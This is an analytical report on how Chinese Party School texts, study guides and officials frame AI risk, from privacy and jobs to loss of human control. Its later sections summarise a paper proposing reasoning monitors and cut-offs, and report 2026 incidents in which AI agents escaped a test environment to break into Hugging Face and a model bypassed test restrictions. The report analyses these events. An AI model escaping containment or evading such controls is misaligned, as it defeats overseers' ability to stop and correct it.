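Privacy gets little space in these texts. Li Shenglong argues that the abuse of personal information can easily cause a crisis of trust among users. He describes the harm mainly as lost confidence in the technology, and less as an injury to the person whose medical records have leaked. This fits his essay's aim of healthy growth for the AI industry, because people stop using services they distrust. Wang Yukai lists data security as a keyword of his article, but not as one of his six challenges.

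In his essay, Li presents reducing China's dependence on foreign technology as a task for the state. He wants special funds and policy incentives to help companies and research institutes develop high-end chips and basic software. He also calls for a "digital sovereignty" framework, with tighter control over the country's data and where it goes. None of this is in his earlier list of risks.

The April 2025 summary of Xi's remarks also discusses chips and risk in separate paragraphs. This separation affects what officials worry about. A shortage of American chips threatens China's growth and independence, while opacity and bias threaten the people who use AI or are affected by its decisions. Ending the shortage would not remove these risks, because even an entirely Chinese system with enough chips can be unfair or leak data.

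### Jobs, inequality and crime

Neither journal abstract mentions unemployment, nor does Li Shenglong's list of risks. Li discusses work only as something AI will improve, and quotes Xi on creating more intelligent ways of working and living. In his 2018 letter to the World AI Conference, Xi named employment among the issues AI raises, so the subject is permitted, and an author writing about job losses could cite the letter.

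Wang Yukai, Zhang and Li Shenglong are more interested in unequal access to AI than in people losing their livelihoods because of it. Wang puts the digital divide last of his six challenges, and Zhang puts the gap between scholars with good and bad access to AI last of his three dangers. Li raises the gap between countries in his final remedy, on international cooperation, where he suggests sharing Chinese achievements through digital projects under the Belt and Road programme.

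The articles also do not discuss criminals' use of AI. Li Shenglong warns against the abuse of technology and personal data, but he does not describe fraud with cloned voices, forged pornography or automated hacking. Articles on these subjects may well exist in police academy journals or on other pages of *Study Times*, but a search for general articles on AI governance would tend to miss them. Such a search may also have missed articles on disasters. Weng Chunlu's *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), a paper by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, compares the worst AI accidents to Chernobyl, so the school's students can at least write about the subject.

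### Articles that treat AI mainly as an opportunity

The clearest case is Li Chunyan's article, which treats the flawed values of AI-generated text as a defect to correct in pursuit of a larger goal, a stronger Chinese voice abroad. Zhang also expects AI to give scholars new energy, and he treats the three dangers he describes as reasons to set conditions on its use.

Li Shenglong spends more time on risk but explains growth first. He cites forecasts by International Data Corporation, a market research firm, that world investment in AI will rise from $315.8 billion in 2024 to $815.9 billion in 2028, with China's share passing $100 billion. He also cites the State Council's 2030 target of an AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan that supports related industries worth ten times as much. He names several problems before these figures, including data abuse and biased algorithms, but explains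 them only after listing AI's uses, from farming to finance. There he repeats Xi's pairing of unprecedented opportunities with unprecedented risks as his own words.

Li also argues that regulation is good for business, because clear and fair rules would give companies the confidence to invest and so speed up the development of smart factories, smart cities and digital government. This is a practical version of coordinating development and security, but it makes the two goals look easier to reconcile than they are. For example, rules that make companies disclose how their algorithms work may reassure investors in one firm and drive them away from another. Li gives no case in which officials would have to accept slower growth for greater safety.

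Both journal abstracts also mention the benefits of AI before its problems. Wang Yukai cites "productivity dividends," and Wang Zengjie and Yuan Jianwei cite faster propaganda before the five failures.

### Does political risk dominate?

Political danger comes first in two of the four articles, Li Chunyan's and the one on ideology. Wang Yukai's puts slow governance first, and Zhang's puts dependence on algorithms first. These rankings mostly reflect each writer's choice of subject. Two set out to write about propaganda and were bound to find that AI threatens it, just as a university leader found that AI threatens scholarship.

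Articles about AI in general are a better test, because their authors can choose among many dangers. Only Wang Yukai's article and Li Shenglong's essay are this general, and neither lists a threat to the party's ideology. Wang's omission is less surprising, because he was looking for problems that all countries share, and few other governments share the party's concern about how chatbots explain Xi Jinping's thought. Li wrote about governance inside China and had no such reason to leave ideology out.

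Li may have thought that the state already had the political danger under control. He praises the 2023 rules on generative AI as part of the foundation of Chinese regulation, and those rules require AI-generated content to uphold the core socialist values. He criticizes gaps in the law, and political content is one of the areas with the fewest gaps. He also tells officials to govern AI according to the comprehensive national security concept, which puts political security first, so officials trained in that doctrine would not need him to repeat the point.

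Party school authors put political risk first when they write about propaganda, but the two professors who wrote about AI more broadly worried more that the state would regulate it too slowly. The evidence therefore doesn't show that political risk dominates overall.

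## What do study guides, textbooks and courses teach officials about AI?

After a major party meeting, officials must study its decisions, and party publishers supply books to help them. Six days after the Central Committee's Third Plenum closed in July 2024, three publishers launched five books of documents and study guides in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum documents, study guides released* (2024). A guide to the plenum's resolution has an entry on AI, and most of what follows is based on that one entry.

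The search did not cover the guide to the 15th Five-Year Plan, the 2023 to 2027 national training plan for officials, national security textbooks, AI primers, or AI courses at the Central Party School and the leadership academies. Any of these may contain much more about risk.

### One sentence in the resolution

The resolution is about 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures, which the party wants to complete by 2029. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, Bit Wise's selection of quotations for the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts four mentions of AI in the resolution. The first promotes AI as a strategic industry, the second calls for better ways to develop and manage generative AI, the third names AI as a field for international cooperation, and the fourth is about safety.

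The Chinese text, 建立人工智能安全监管制度, is twelve characters long and forms the second half of a sentence on cybersecurity. The party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, translates it more literally in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." Interpret: China, a CSIS project, uses "AI security regulatory system" in its partial translation of the study guide, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*.

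The translators disagree partly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Interpret: China uses "safety" in the title of the guide's entry on AI and "security" for the same phrase in the text below. *Jianguan* is also hard to translate. It is the ordinary word for what a bank or drug regulator does, which includes making rules and punishing those who break them. The official English translation, "oversight", sounds milder because it suggests watching.

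Sheehan infers from the sentence's position that the party was thinking of large-scale threats to the public. The sentence appears in the resolution's part on national security, under "public security governance", after disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological risks. He rules out chatbots' political content as the concern because the resolution deals with generative AI in another section, on the internet and public opinion.

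The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, combined the two passages and presented the safety system as part of the plan to manage generative AI. The layout of the resolution favours Sheehan's reading, although the first half of the sentence suggests that the drafters were probably also thinking of hackers. AI safety was still grouped with disasters in early 2025, when AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI, reported that government plans for public safety and emergencies referred to AI safety.

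### Who compiled the guide?

The guide has at least 101 numbered entries, although its Chinese title says a hundred questions. Each entry quotes a line of the resolution and explains it in a page or two. Entry 97, on AI, comes between entries on national security and the army.

Teams at two party publishers compiled the guide. Study Press belongs to the party's Propaganda Department, which founded it in 1993, and mostly publishes study materials for officials, according to Interpret: China. Party Building Books belongs to the Organization Department, which manages officials' careers. Both were among the three publishers at the July launch, so the guide was probably one of the five books launched there. The Central Party School does not appear among the compilers.

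The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) reported that Xi "is said to have personally edited" the study guide for officials. In an October talk, *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, had co-edited the official study materials.

Neither gave a source or the book's title. They may also have drawn on the same information, since Concordia AI had translated an official explanation of the AI sentence soon after the plenum. The party published more than one study guide, so Xi's name could belong to a different volume from the one with entry 97.

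Xi's part in the resolution is easier to establish, because the party published a 21-page explanation of it by him. *Resolution Articulates Continuity with Incremental Reforms* (2024), a note to clients from the consultancy Hutong Research, points out that Premier Li Qiang was not in the resolution's high-level drafting group. Someone may have carried the leaders' names over from the resolution to the guide that explains it, but that is a guess. The guide's imprint page could show whether it credits Xi as an editor, but not whether he read the entry on AI.

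### What entry 97 says

The entry explains why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety. It first repeats Xi's 2018 remarks on the lead goose, potential risks and "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, so officials learned the meaning of a 2024 decision from remarks made six years earlier.

The first of the entry's three reasons is how fast AI is progressing. According to the entry, large models and generative AI have brought a breakthrough, and AI may now change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It concludes that officials should act early to prevent harm and reduce the risks as far as possible.

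Employment comes first in this list, although the party school articles on AI governance didn't include it among the risks. The entry doesn't say how many jobs might be lost or which ones. It warns of effects on government management, economic security, social stability and global governance, which are more the concerns of officials than of people who have lost their jobs. The list leaves out political content from chatbots, which fits the resolution's separate treatment of generative AI.

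The guide describes large models as examples of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which Interpret: China translates as "general AI". The Chinese term is also the usual one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can match people at most mental work. But the guide applies it to systems that already existed in 2024, so this isn't evidence that the compilers expected human-level machines.

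The second reason is economic. AI is an important engine of "high-quality development", the party's term for growth that depends more on technology and efficiency than on volume. The entry warns against repeating the mistake of "development first, governance later" and calls for China to do both at once. It says officials should assess every "disruptive innovation" for loopholes or blind spots and deal with them promptly. Taken literally, this would require somebody to review each major advance in AI, but the entry does not say who.

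The third reason is diplomatic. The entry mentions American safety standards, European legislation and the 2023 British AI safety summit without criticism, and presents China as another responsible power with its own proposals. An official reading this would gather that regulating AI is normal among large countries and need not mean falling behind. The passage then opposes "small yard, high fence" (rendered in the translation as "walled gardens"), the American phrase for tight export controls on a limited set of technologies.

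Other entries are more practical. The one on social credit, the system for recording whether companies and people keep their promises, also addresses why reform is necessary, but it ends with five tasks, including faster legislation and better data sharing. Entry 97 could teach a county party secretary why AI safety matters, but not what to do about it. It lists no tasks, names no ministry, sets no deadline and does not explain what a regulator should test before a company releases a model.

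### Was the growth "uninhibited"?

The best-known line in the entry is 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长. The Economist and Interpret: China differ in their translations of this line and of a phrase from the third part of the entry.

| Chinese | The Economist | Interpret: China |
|---|---|---|
| 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长 | "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety" | "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety" |
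| 攸关全人类命运 | AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" | AI is "tied to the destiny of all mankind" |

The difference in the first row comes from *cufang*, which means rough or careless in everyday speech. In economics it describes "extensive" growth, which comes from adding labour, land and capital instead of using them better. Chinese officials have heard for decades that their economy must stop relying on this kind of growth. They would probably read the line as a warning against crude, wasteful expansion that is also dangerous.

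"Uninhibited" suggests an industry without restraints that the state now intends to hold back. An English reader could easily conclude that the guide advocates slower AI development. The sentence does demand regulation, but it also calls for development and governance to proceed together, and the heading above it is about achieving growth. "Extensive" is more accurate, though few readers without an economics degree would understand it. "Crude growth that sacrifices safety" would be closer to what an official reads.

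In the second row, *youguan* means that AI has a bearing on humanity's fate, which is weaker than determining it. The Economist also reported that AI must always be controllable because so much depends on it. The guide contains both ideas but doesn't give one as the reason for the other. Its sentence on humanity's fate continues with the statement that all countries take AI regulation seriously. "Controllable" appears earlier, in Xi's formula.

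The Economist's third point, that regulation should be pre-emptive rather than reactive, is a fair summary. Entry 97 calls for "forward-looking prevention". A neighbouring entry on the national security system says the government should move from responding after the event to warning before it.

### AI in the rest of the guide

That neighbouring entry also describes China's security situation as extremely severe and notes that party regulations make party committees responsible for national security. Entry 97 calls AI safety an important part of the comprehensive national security concept. An official who read the two entries together could conclude that his own committee is responsible for AI risks in its territory, though the guide never says so directly.

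Elsewhere, the guide presents AI mostly as a source of growth. Entry 17, on the "new productive forces" that the party expects from advanced technology, lists AI among the fields in which China is applying innovations faster. The entry also contains a warning about investment, not AI safety. It says local governments should not all rush into the same new industries and create a bubble, and should choose projects that suit local conditions. This may have been more useful to many officials than advice about AI safety, since a county is more likely to waste money on an industrial park than to build a dangerous model.

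In entry 22, on supply chains, "controllable" means independent of foreign suppliers, as it does in Xi's paragraph on chips. Entry 97 uses the same word to describe safe AI. A local official who bought Chinese chips and a Chinese model could therefore believe he had made the city's AI safe, when he had dealt only with the danger of American sanctions.

### Other official explanations

Other commentary on the AI sentence came from outside the party schools in the weeks after the plenum. Sheehan compares an official explainer, which lists the same risks as entry 97, with a more technical opinion article in the *People's Daily*. The article discussed the safety risks of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into ways to keep general-purpose models controllable.

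Zhuang Rongwen, who headed China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, discussed AI in an interview with Xinhua on 12 August 2024. According to AI Safety in China's summary, he wanted China to strengthen its own large models and computing capacity, guide their use in different industries, and develop standards to maintain safety "bottom lines", or limits that nobody may cross.

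An official who wanted to know what the resolution required would have read about social disruption in the guide, technical research in the *People's Daily*, and standards in the interview. These three accounts don't contradict each other, but only Zhuang spoke for a department with power over AI companies, and he put domestic models and their uses before safety.

### What did officials have to read?

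The resolution itself was compulsory reading. Hunan University of Science and Technology issued a reading pack for its party leaders on 22 July 2024, four days after the plenum closed. The pack contained the plenum's communiqué, the full resolution, a report of a Politburo session on party discipline and a selection of Xi's remarks against bureaucratic habits. The resolution took up 37 pages, and its clause on AI safety would have filled less than a line.

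The university's party committee members, its senior managers and the party secretaries of its faculties and departments were to meet at 3pm on Friday 26 July to discuss the texts. The president was to chair the meeting, whose theme was deepening reform. Attendees also had to sum up a campaign on party discipline, so they would have had limited time to discuss AI safety.

On the day of that meeting, the party committee for staff at Fujian province's drug regulator issued its own pack, which included the resolution, several texts by Xi, reports of provincial meetings and Fujian's workplace safety regulations. Its readers may have paid more attention than most to the passage on public security, because it mentions drug safety shortly before AI. They already inspect factories and deal with defective products, so they would have had some idea of what a *jianguan* system involves.

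Neither pack lists the study guide. This is unsurprising for the Hunan pack, which came out two days before the guide's launch. Two packs are too few to show how widely officials used the guide, but they suggest that an official could complete the required reading without seeing entry 97 or its line about crude growth. The guide is official because party presses compiled it to explain a party decision, but officials were not necessarily required to read it.

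Commercial books have even less standing. A publisher can put "for cadres" on the cover of an AI primer to sell it to officials, so the label does not prove that any party committee assigned it. Better evidence would be a circular like the one in Hunan, with a date, a list of texts and the names of those who must attend.

### The Five-Year Plan round

The study cycle began again in October 2025, when the Fourth Plenum adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan. The CPC Central Committee's *Communiqué of the Fourth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2025) calls studying the plenum a major political task for the whole party and orders study activities and lectures. Xi's January 2026 speech at the Central Party School was part of this round.

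The communiqué's passages on technology and national security do not mention AI. The technology passage calls for breakthroughs in core technologies and progress on "Digital China". The security passage calls for better public safety governance, the heading under which the 2024 resolution had placed AI safety. The communiqué is a summary, and the recommendations and their study guide have much more room for detail. Still, officials who read only the communiqué would have learned that technology is an opportunity and that public safety is a duty, but not that AI might be relevant to both.

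### Officials' own use of AI

Officials also use AI themselves, to draft speeches, summarise reports or answer questions from the public. Entry 97 gives no advice about this and treats AI only as something they regulate. The central government's guidance on large models in government offices, reportedly issued in October 2025, is more likely to include such advice, but its contents have not been confirmed for this report.

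The AI Safety Governance Framework covers some of the same problems for a wider audience. A standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration published the first version in September 2024, with advice for everyone from developers to ordinary users. It is a roadmap and has no legal force. The China Media Project lists the accidental release of state secrets among the risks the framework describes. An official could release secrets this way by pasting a confidential report into a public chatbot to get a summary.

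The framework also warns that models present false answers as fact. The head of the Chinese software company Qihoo 360 had admitted a month earlier that developers could not eliminate such errors with existing technology. The committee advises users not to rely on AI alone when making decisions. For an official, this would mean checking every figure and legal reference in an AI-written draft, which would reduce the time AI saves.

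Responsibility for a bad decision is harder to settle because of the opacity Li Shenglong described. If a city office refuses someone a benefit on a model's recommendation, the official who signed the refusal may be unable to explain it. The framework recommends research into more explainable systems, which could help eventually, but officials already have to explain such refusals to applicants.

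## Do these texts ever mention AI that escapes human control?

The search found one text by a Party School author that mentions AI escaping human control. In a 2025 paper, Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, describes this as the worst case. The paper appeared in *China Soft Science*, a policy research journal that does not belong to the school. The search found no article naming this danger in *Study Times* or any other Party School publication.

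Such articles are easy to miscount, because Chinese authors use the word "controllable" (*kekong*) for four different things.

| Kind of control | Who controls what | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | China controls its own supply of chips and software | A foreign government cuts off the supply |
| State control | The party and its regulators control companies and content | A chatbot contradicts the party, or a company ignores the rules |
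| Reliability | Engineers and operators control a system in use | Hospital software gives a wrong diagnosis |
| Human control | People control an AI that pursues goals of its own | The AI gets round its restrictions and nobody can stop it |

Achieving one kind of control doesn't ensure the others. A company could build a model on Chinese chips and train it never to contradict the party, and the model could still escape its test environment.

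Chinese writers also lack a settled definition of *shikong* (loss of control) for AI. Tsinghua University's glossary of AI risk terms (2025) found none in the Chinese literature, so it uses the word's two ordinary senses: a thing no longer works according to the rules or people's wishes, or people can no longer operate and manage it. The first sense includes ordinary malfunctions that few people would call an escape, such as a lift stopping between floors.

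### How one phrase covers all four

Zhang Hongshi (2026), head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, uses three of the meanings in *Accelerating the Construction of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, which the *People's Daily* printed on 1 December 2026. He opens with Xi's demand of July 2026 that AI remain under human control. In his paragraph on technology, "safe and controllable" means reliability, which he says engineers should improve through sturdier models, better testing and ways to trace AI-generated content. Two paragraphs later it means state control, with admission rules for high-risk uses, a register of algorithms and a list of forbidden practices.

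Zhang Hongshi mentions *shikong* (loss of control) once, in a list of risks that begins with hallucinations, data abuse and deepfakes. He then names "system loss of control" and malicious use as sources of danger to public safety and ethics. For high-risk systems, he wants close monitoring, audit trails and a human backstop. These measures could help against a system that escapes human control, but he doesn't explain how such a system would differ from an unreliable one.

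In *Red Flag Manuscripts*, the party theory journal that also published Li Shenglong's essay, Yang Jianlei (2026) is mainly concerned with China's technological independence. He wants China to follow an "independent and controllable" path because it still depends on others for high-end training chips, and because foreign companies dominate the software frameworks that developers use.

Yang also leaves little room for the fourth meaning. He describes AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or moral judgement of its own, and warns that people who mistake it for a kind of digital life may misjudge strategy. But a system can pursue the wrong goal without being conscious, just as a chess program works against its opponent's plans without being conscious.

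For state control, the nearest example is a *Study Times* article, reported here at second hand. The Common Sense's *Beijing Looks to Hard-Wire Party Values into AI Systems* describes the article as the ideological framework for AI that reflects and promotes the party's values. The South African outlet is openly critical of the party, so its summary needs some caution, but the aim it describes matches earlier regulation. Sheehan notes that China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations" meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic or social rights.

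Military texts come closer to discussing human control of AI. According to AI Safety in China, the State Council's November 2025 arms control white paper calls for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" and for people to keep control of weapon systems. But the concern could be that commanders will leave too much to machines that work as designed, rather than that AI will escape human control.

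### Was Chen Yixin worried about runaway AI?

In August 2024, Sheehan wrote that senior leaders had for years used the official phrase "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts that suggested they were focused on national security and sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. In spring 2025, Concordia AI saw a hint of a different meaning in an essay by an official named Chen.

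Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 15 April 2025 in *Qiushi*, which is not a Party School publication. His ministry handles foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and political security. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, the essay covers threats from terrorism to Taiwanese independence and has one paragraph on technology, in which AI is the only technology Chen names. He calls its development "explosive", complains that advanced countries maliciously hold back latecomers, and says new technologies could reshape civilisation, global power and the way governments manage society. He then asks for better risk assessment to keep technology safe, reliable and controllable.

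Concordia AI thought the slogan suggested concern about loss of control. The newsletter gives no other evidence for this, and the same issue describes the slogan as "not new" when covering Xi's use of it at the Politburo session ten days later. Chen's complaint about countries that block latecomers suggests that the slogan is about independence instead.

Chen wrote about AI again in September 2026, this time at length and in the government magazine *Zhongguo Wangxin*. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) lists the six risks he named:

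- hostile forces use forged videos and automated accounts to spread political rumours
- cyberattacks become cheaper and easier
- Chinese users leak sensitive data through foreign AI products
- certain countries monopolise the technology
- AI disrupts the way society is governed
- AI changes warfare

None of the six is an AI that acts against its own operators. Chen also warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He wrote this two months after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company, so he could have cited that break-in as an example of runaway AI. Sheehan's reading therefore fits Chen better than Concordia AI's does, at least judging by these two essays.

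Officials who mean human control have had a clearer phrase since at least September 2021, when an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". Xi's 2023 initiative for foreign governments repeated the idea. An author's choice between that phrase and "controllable" is better evidence of what they mean than the slogan alone.

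It is harder to interpret a text that doesn't mention the risk. Gao Wen left Xi's line on risk out of his 2025 essay in the *People's Daily*. Four years earlier, Sheehan reports, Gao had co-written a paper on machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. He and his co-authors wrote that without enough countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Someone who read only the newspaper essay would not have guessed that Gao had studied the subject.

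### What the search covered

The search paired 学习时报 (*Study Times*) and 中央党校 (Central Party School) with these Chinese terms:

- 人工智能 (artificial intelligence)
- 失控 (loss of control)
- 失控风险 (risk of loss of control)
- 超级智能 (superintelligence)
- 人类控制 (human control)
- 人类始终掌控 (humans always in command)

The search did not include 自我复制 (self-replication) or a phrase for goals that an AI sets itself, and it did not cover the newspaper's own website. It could easily have missed an article that described the danger in other words.

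Judging by the abstracts and Jane Cai's report, none of the party school articles compared earlier lists loss of control as a danger. Entry 97 of the study guide doesn't either. The closest Li Shenglong comes is mentioning value alignment, which he doesn't connect to runaway AI. Zhang Donggang wants AI to proceed "under control", but he is writing about how scholars use it.

### Weng Chunlu's AI "Chernobyl"

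Weng's ten-page paper appeared in the June 2025 issue. He studies national security policy in the school's department of politics and law, and a state-funded project on national security law supported the work. He starts from "bottom-line thinking", Xi's instruction to prepare for the worst, but unusually for this literature, he never quotes Xi. The thinkers he cites include Marx, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and Hans Jonas, a philosopher who argued that technology must not endanger the living conditions of future generations.

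Weng takes from Giddens the idea that modernisation creates forces that obstruct it. Nuclear power provided energy but also led to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and he thinks AI could cause a disaster on that scale. He complains that other researchers treat AI like any other social problem and so do not plan for an extreme one.

His review of their work shows how broad *shikong* can be. He groups three concerns under technical loss of control: Nick Bostrom's fear of an AI that improves itself faster than people can control it, a study of cleaning robots that pursue badly specified goals, and a Chinese law professor's warning that foreign chatbots could spread hostile ideology. The first two are about machines that do what nobody wanted, but the third is about sovereignty and could apply even to a chatbot that works perfectly.

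Weng distinguishes sudden crises that nobody foresaw ("black swans") from visible dangers that people ignore until too late ("grey rhinos"). He counts a medical AI that makes a fatal error for reasons nobody can trace as a black swan, and racial bias in face recognition as a grey rhino. He gives the same two causes for both. The first is that people and AI systems reach conclusions in such different ways that neither can follow the other. The second is that AI acts so fast that a small error can become irreversible, as when trading programs set off a market crash or a drone strikes the wrong target.

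#### From two stages to four

According to Weng, governments usually control risk in two stages. At the process stage, officials watch a danger develop and decide whether to step in. At the outcome stage, they choose measures against the damage they expect.

He argues that officials who take this approach pay too little attention to who or what creates the risk, so their rules fit badly and those responsible face only light consequences. They also stop considering the risk once the damage is done, although its effects continue. He therefore adds a stage at each end, so his four-stage "avoidance" covers subject, process, outcome, and then process again, meaning the effects on later generations.

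Weng's scheme fits Chernobyl, though Weng doesn't apply it there. The subject would be the reactor and the people who designed and ran it, the process would be a badly managed test, the outcome would be an explosion, and the second process would be decades of contamination.

He attaches a principle to each of the three steps between stages. Transparency links subject to process, because people cannot correct a decision or assign blame for it if they cannot trace it. Prevention links process to outcome. Interruption links outcome to the second process by stopping today's damage from passing to later generations. Each principle has three sets of measures.

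| Principle | Problem | Technical measures | Rules and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Opaque algorithms | Standard tools for tracing each decision | Audits by disinterested third parties, without publication of source code |
| Transparency | Users cannot tell what an AI is about to do | Displays of key decisions and the reasons for them; warnings about unusual use | A way for users to correct misjudgements |
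| Transparency | Untraceable data | Tags that record origin and use; deletion that really removes data | Records that support privacy claims and help auditors find faulty data |
| Prevention | Outdated safety limits | Constant adjustment to the system's state, its surroundings and past accidents | Outside review, safety levels that users can see, compensation for reduced service |
| Prevention | The worst case | Monitoring of the system's reasoning, an ethics check it cannot bypass, a physical cut-off | Risk classes, a worldwide freeze on similar systems, lifelong liability for developers |
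| Prevention | Reliance on one safeguard | A simple offline version for basic services | More backup for riskier systems; at least three different fallback designs |
| Interruption | Energy use | Training that rewards efficiency; power matched to the task; meters that report excess use | Public rankings, an energy tax, liability across generations |
| Interruption | "Ethical debt", such as discrimination and stored personal data | Screening of new systems; regular updates to ethical standards | Payments for harm that earlier systems did; ethics credit scores for companies |
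| Interruption | Lost jobs and skills | Tasks reserved for people; displays of the labour that AI replaces | Retraining funds, minimum shares of human work, trial runs of social effects |

Some of these proposals are ordinary engineering, such as the idea that a city that runs its water supply with AI should also be able to run it without AI. Others would need institutions that don't exist. Weng proposes that if one country detects an extreme risk, the same functions should be frozen in similar systems worldwide until each system passes a safety assessment. He doesn't name a body that could order this or explain why an American company would obey it.

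Weng's risk classes are strict. Models that can write code on their own would be classed as high-danger and face a monthly "cognitive audit". Most leading chatbots would now fall into this class. Robot owners would pay a deposit proportional to the most damage the machine could do. Weng doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. He also asks planners to treat extreme scenarios as certain, which would make it hard to decide how much protection is enough.

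#### Runaway AI or human failure?

Chernobyl is an odd model for runaway AI because the reactor had no aims of its own. The disaster happened when operators ran a test on a reactor with dangerous design flaws. Most of Weng's examples are similar. The car that misreads a sign and the medical program that learned from skewed data are unreliable machines, and the people who built or trusted them share the blame.

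Weng's use of the word "subject" adds to the confusion. It refers to people and organisations, such as biotechnology researchers and network operators, when he criticises two-stage control, but in his discussion of AI it often refers to the AI system, with its opacity and unpredictable behaviour.

When he discusses prevention, Weng defines the worst case as the collapse of values, technology and social order after AI escapes human control. He tells planners to assume that the system will keep getting worse after it crosses the safety threshold. In his conclusion, he suggests a profession modelled on the "Wallfacers" of Liu Cixin's science fiction novels. Its members would live entirely apart from AI, so that no AI could learn how they think, and they would be humanity's last "weapon" against it. He admits that this sounds like science fiction.

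He never explains how an AI would go from making a wrong diagnosis to revolting. He comes closest in a passage on learning systems that keep repeating an early error, and on groups of AI systems whose joint behaviour nobody could predict from one of them. That passage explains how AI could cause harm unexpectedly, but not why it would resist correction.

The gap weakens his main safeguard. Weng wants AI to carry a permanent rule that it will self-destruct if it escapes human control, so that it will hold back from escaping. The threat could only deter an AI that wanted to keep running, and that AI would also have a reason to disable the mechanism. His physical cut-off is sounder because it works independently of the algorithm.

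The accident Weng describes in detail is a failure of machines and the people in charge of them, and he adds runaway AI as the extreme case. An official could adopt most of his measures without believing that AI will ever have goals of its own.

### The regulator is more explicit

Chinese regulators have described how AI might escape human control, which Weng leaves out. According to The Straits Times, the first AI Safety Governance Framework, of September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and then compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, a year later, added that a sudden leap in intelligence could come first. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained this principle as a defence against threats to human survival.

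The second version also has practical suggestions. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to an appendix on trustworthy AI that puts human control first and under which people would keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters propose circuit breakers and "one-click control". These resemble Weng's cut-off, but the group that drafted them included Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories and worked under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance.

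Version 2.0, like the first version, is not binding. It covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the regulator's main concern. They also think the framework is mostly for Chinese readers, because earlier guidance quickly led to domestic standards and the regulator released version 2.0 during a Chinese cybersecurity week. Xi, by contrast, has demanded human control mainly when addressing foreign audiences.

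The subject came up again on 10 September 2026, when AI Safety in China reported that the regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology. On 23 September, it covered version 3.0 of the framework. Its headlines show that the regulator was interested in the subject, but they do not give the wording of either text, so it is unclear from them whether the warnings had become stronger.

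Other bodies treat the danger as less urgent. In November 2025, a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a "medium-low priority". It judged the possible harm very high but the near-term likelihood low, according to AI Safety in China, and still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. National guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents mention the risks of the most advanced systems only briefly, AI Safety in China found. A 90-page report on AI agents by the standards committee behind the frameworks deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread. But the report's proposals for limits on autonomy and ways to intervene show some concern for human control, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

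Individual scholars go further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend AI projects that threaten human survival. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University has argued in *People's Tribune*, a journal that the *People's Daily* manages, that such threats belong on the national security agenda.

In January 2026, the *People's Daily* printed a conversation with the AI researcher Zeng Yi. He says that today's method of training AI through human feedback will probably not work on superintelligence, and that slowing down a little is better than leading humanity into disaster (People's Daily, 2026). A Party School author who wanted to discuss runaway AI would therefore have precedent in the party's own newspaper.

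### Reactions to the break-in of July 2026

In mid-July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No Party School article about the incident turned up, but the search terms did not include its name or the companies' names, so *Study Times* may well have covered it.

*Qiushi*'s website published a response within days. In *Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Lose Control?*, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on 24 July that something humanity had long feared had finally happened. Zhong compares the agents to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. Zhong says the agents bore no malice and were removing obstacles to the task they had been given. Zhong concludes that checking every sentence an AI produces won't make its actions safe,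 because the AI can combine thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined.

This explains the problem more clearly than Weng does, and it answers Yang Jianlei's point about consciousness. Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who call the risk real, and asks for clear limits on what agents may decide and do, records of their actions, and built-in safeguards.

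Zhong then says America's market-led approach puts too little emphasis on safety, and cites the break-in as proof. A month later, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reported.

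## How much does this commentary reveal about what China's leaders think?

Foreign readers have argued most about the study guide to the July 2024 plenum, which tells officials that China should give up crude growth that sacrifices safety. Some saw the line as new evidence of Xi's own views, while others thought a party publisher could have printed it in any year. None had access to the leaders' discussions, so all were reasoning from published texts.

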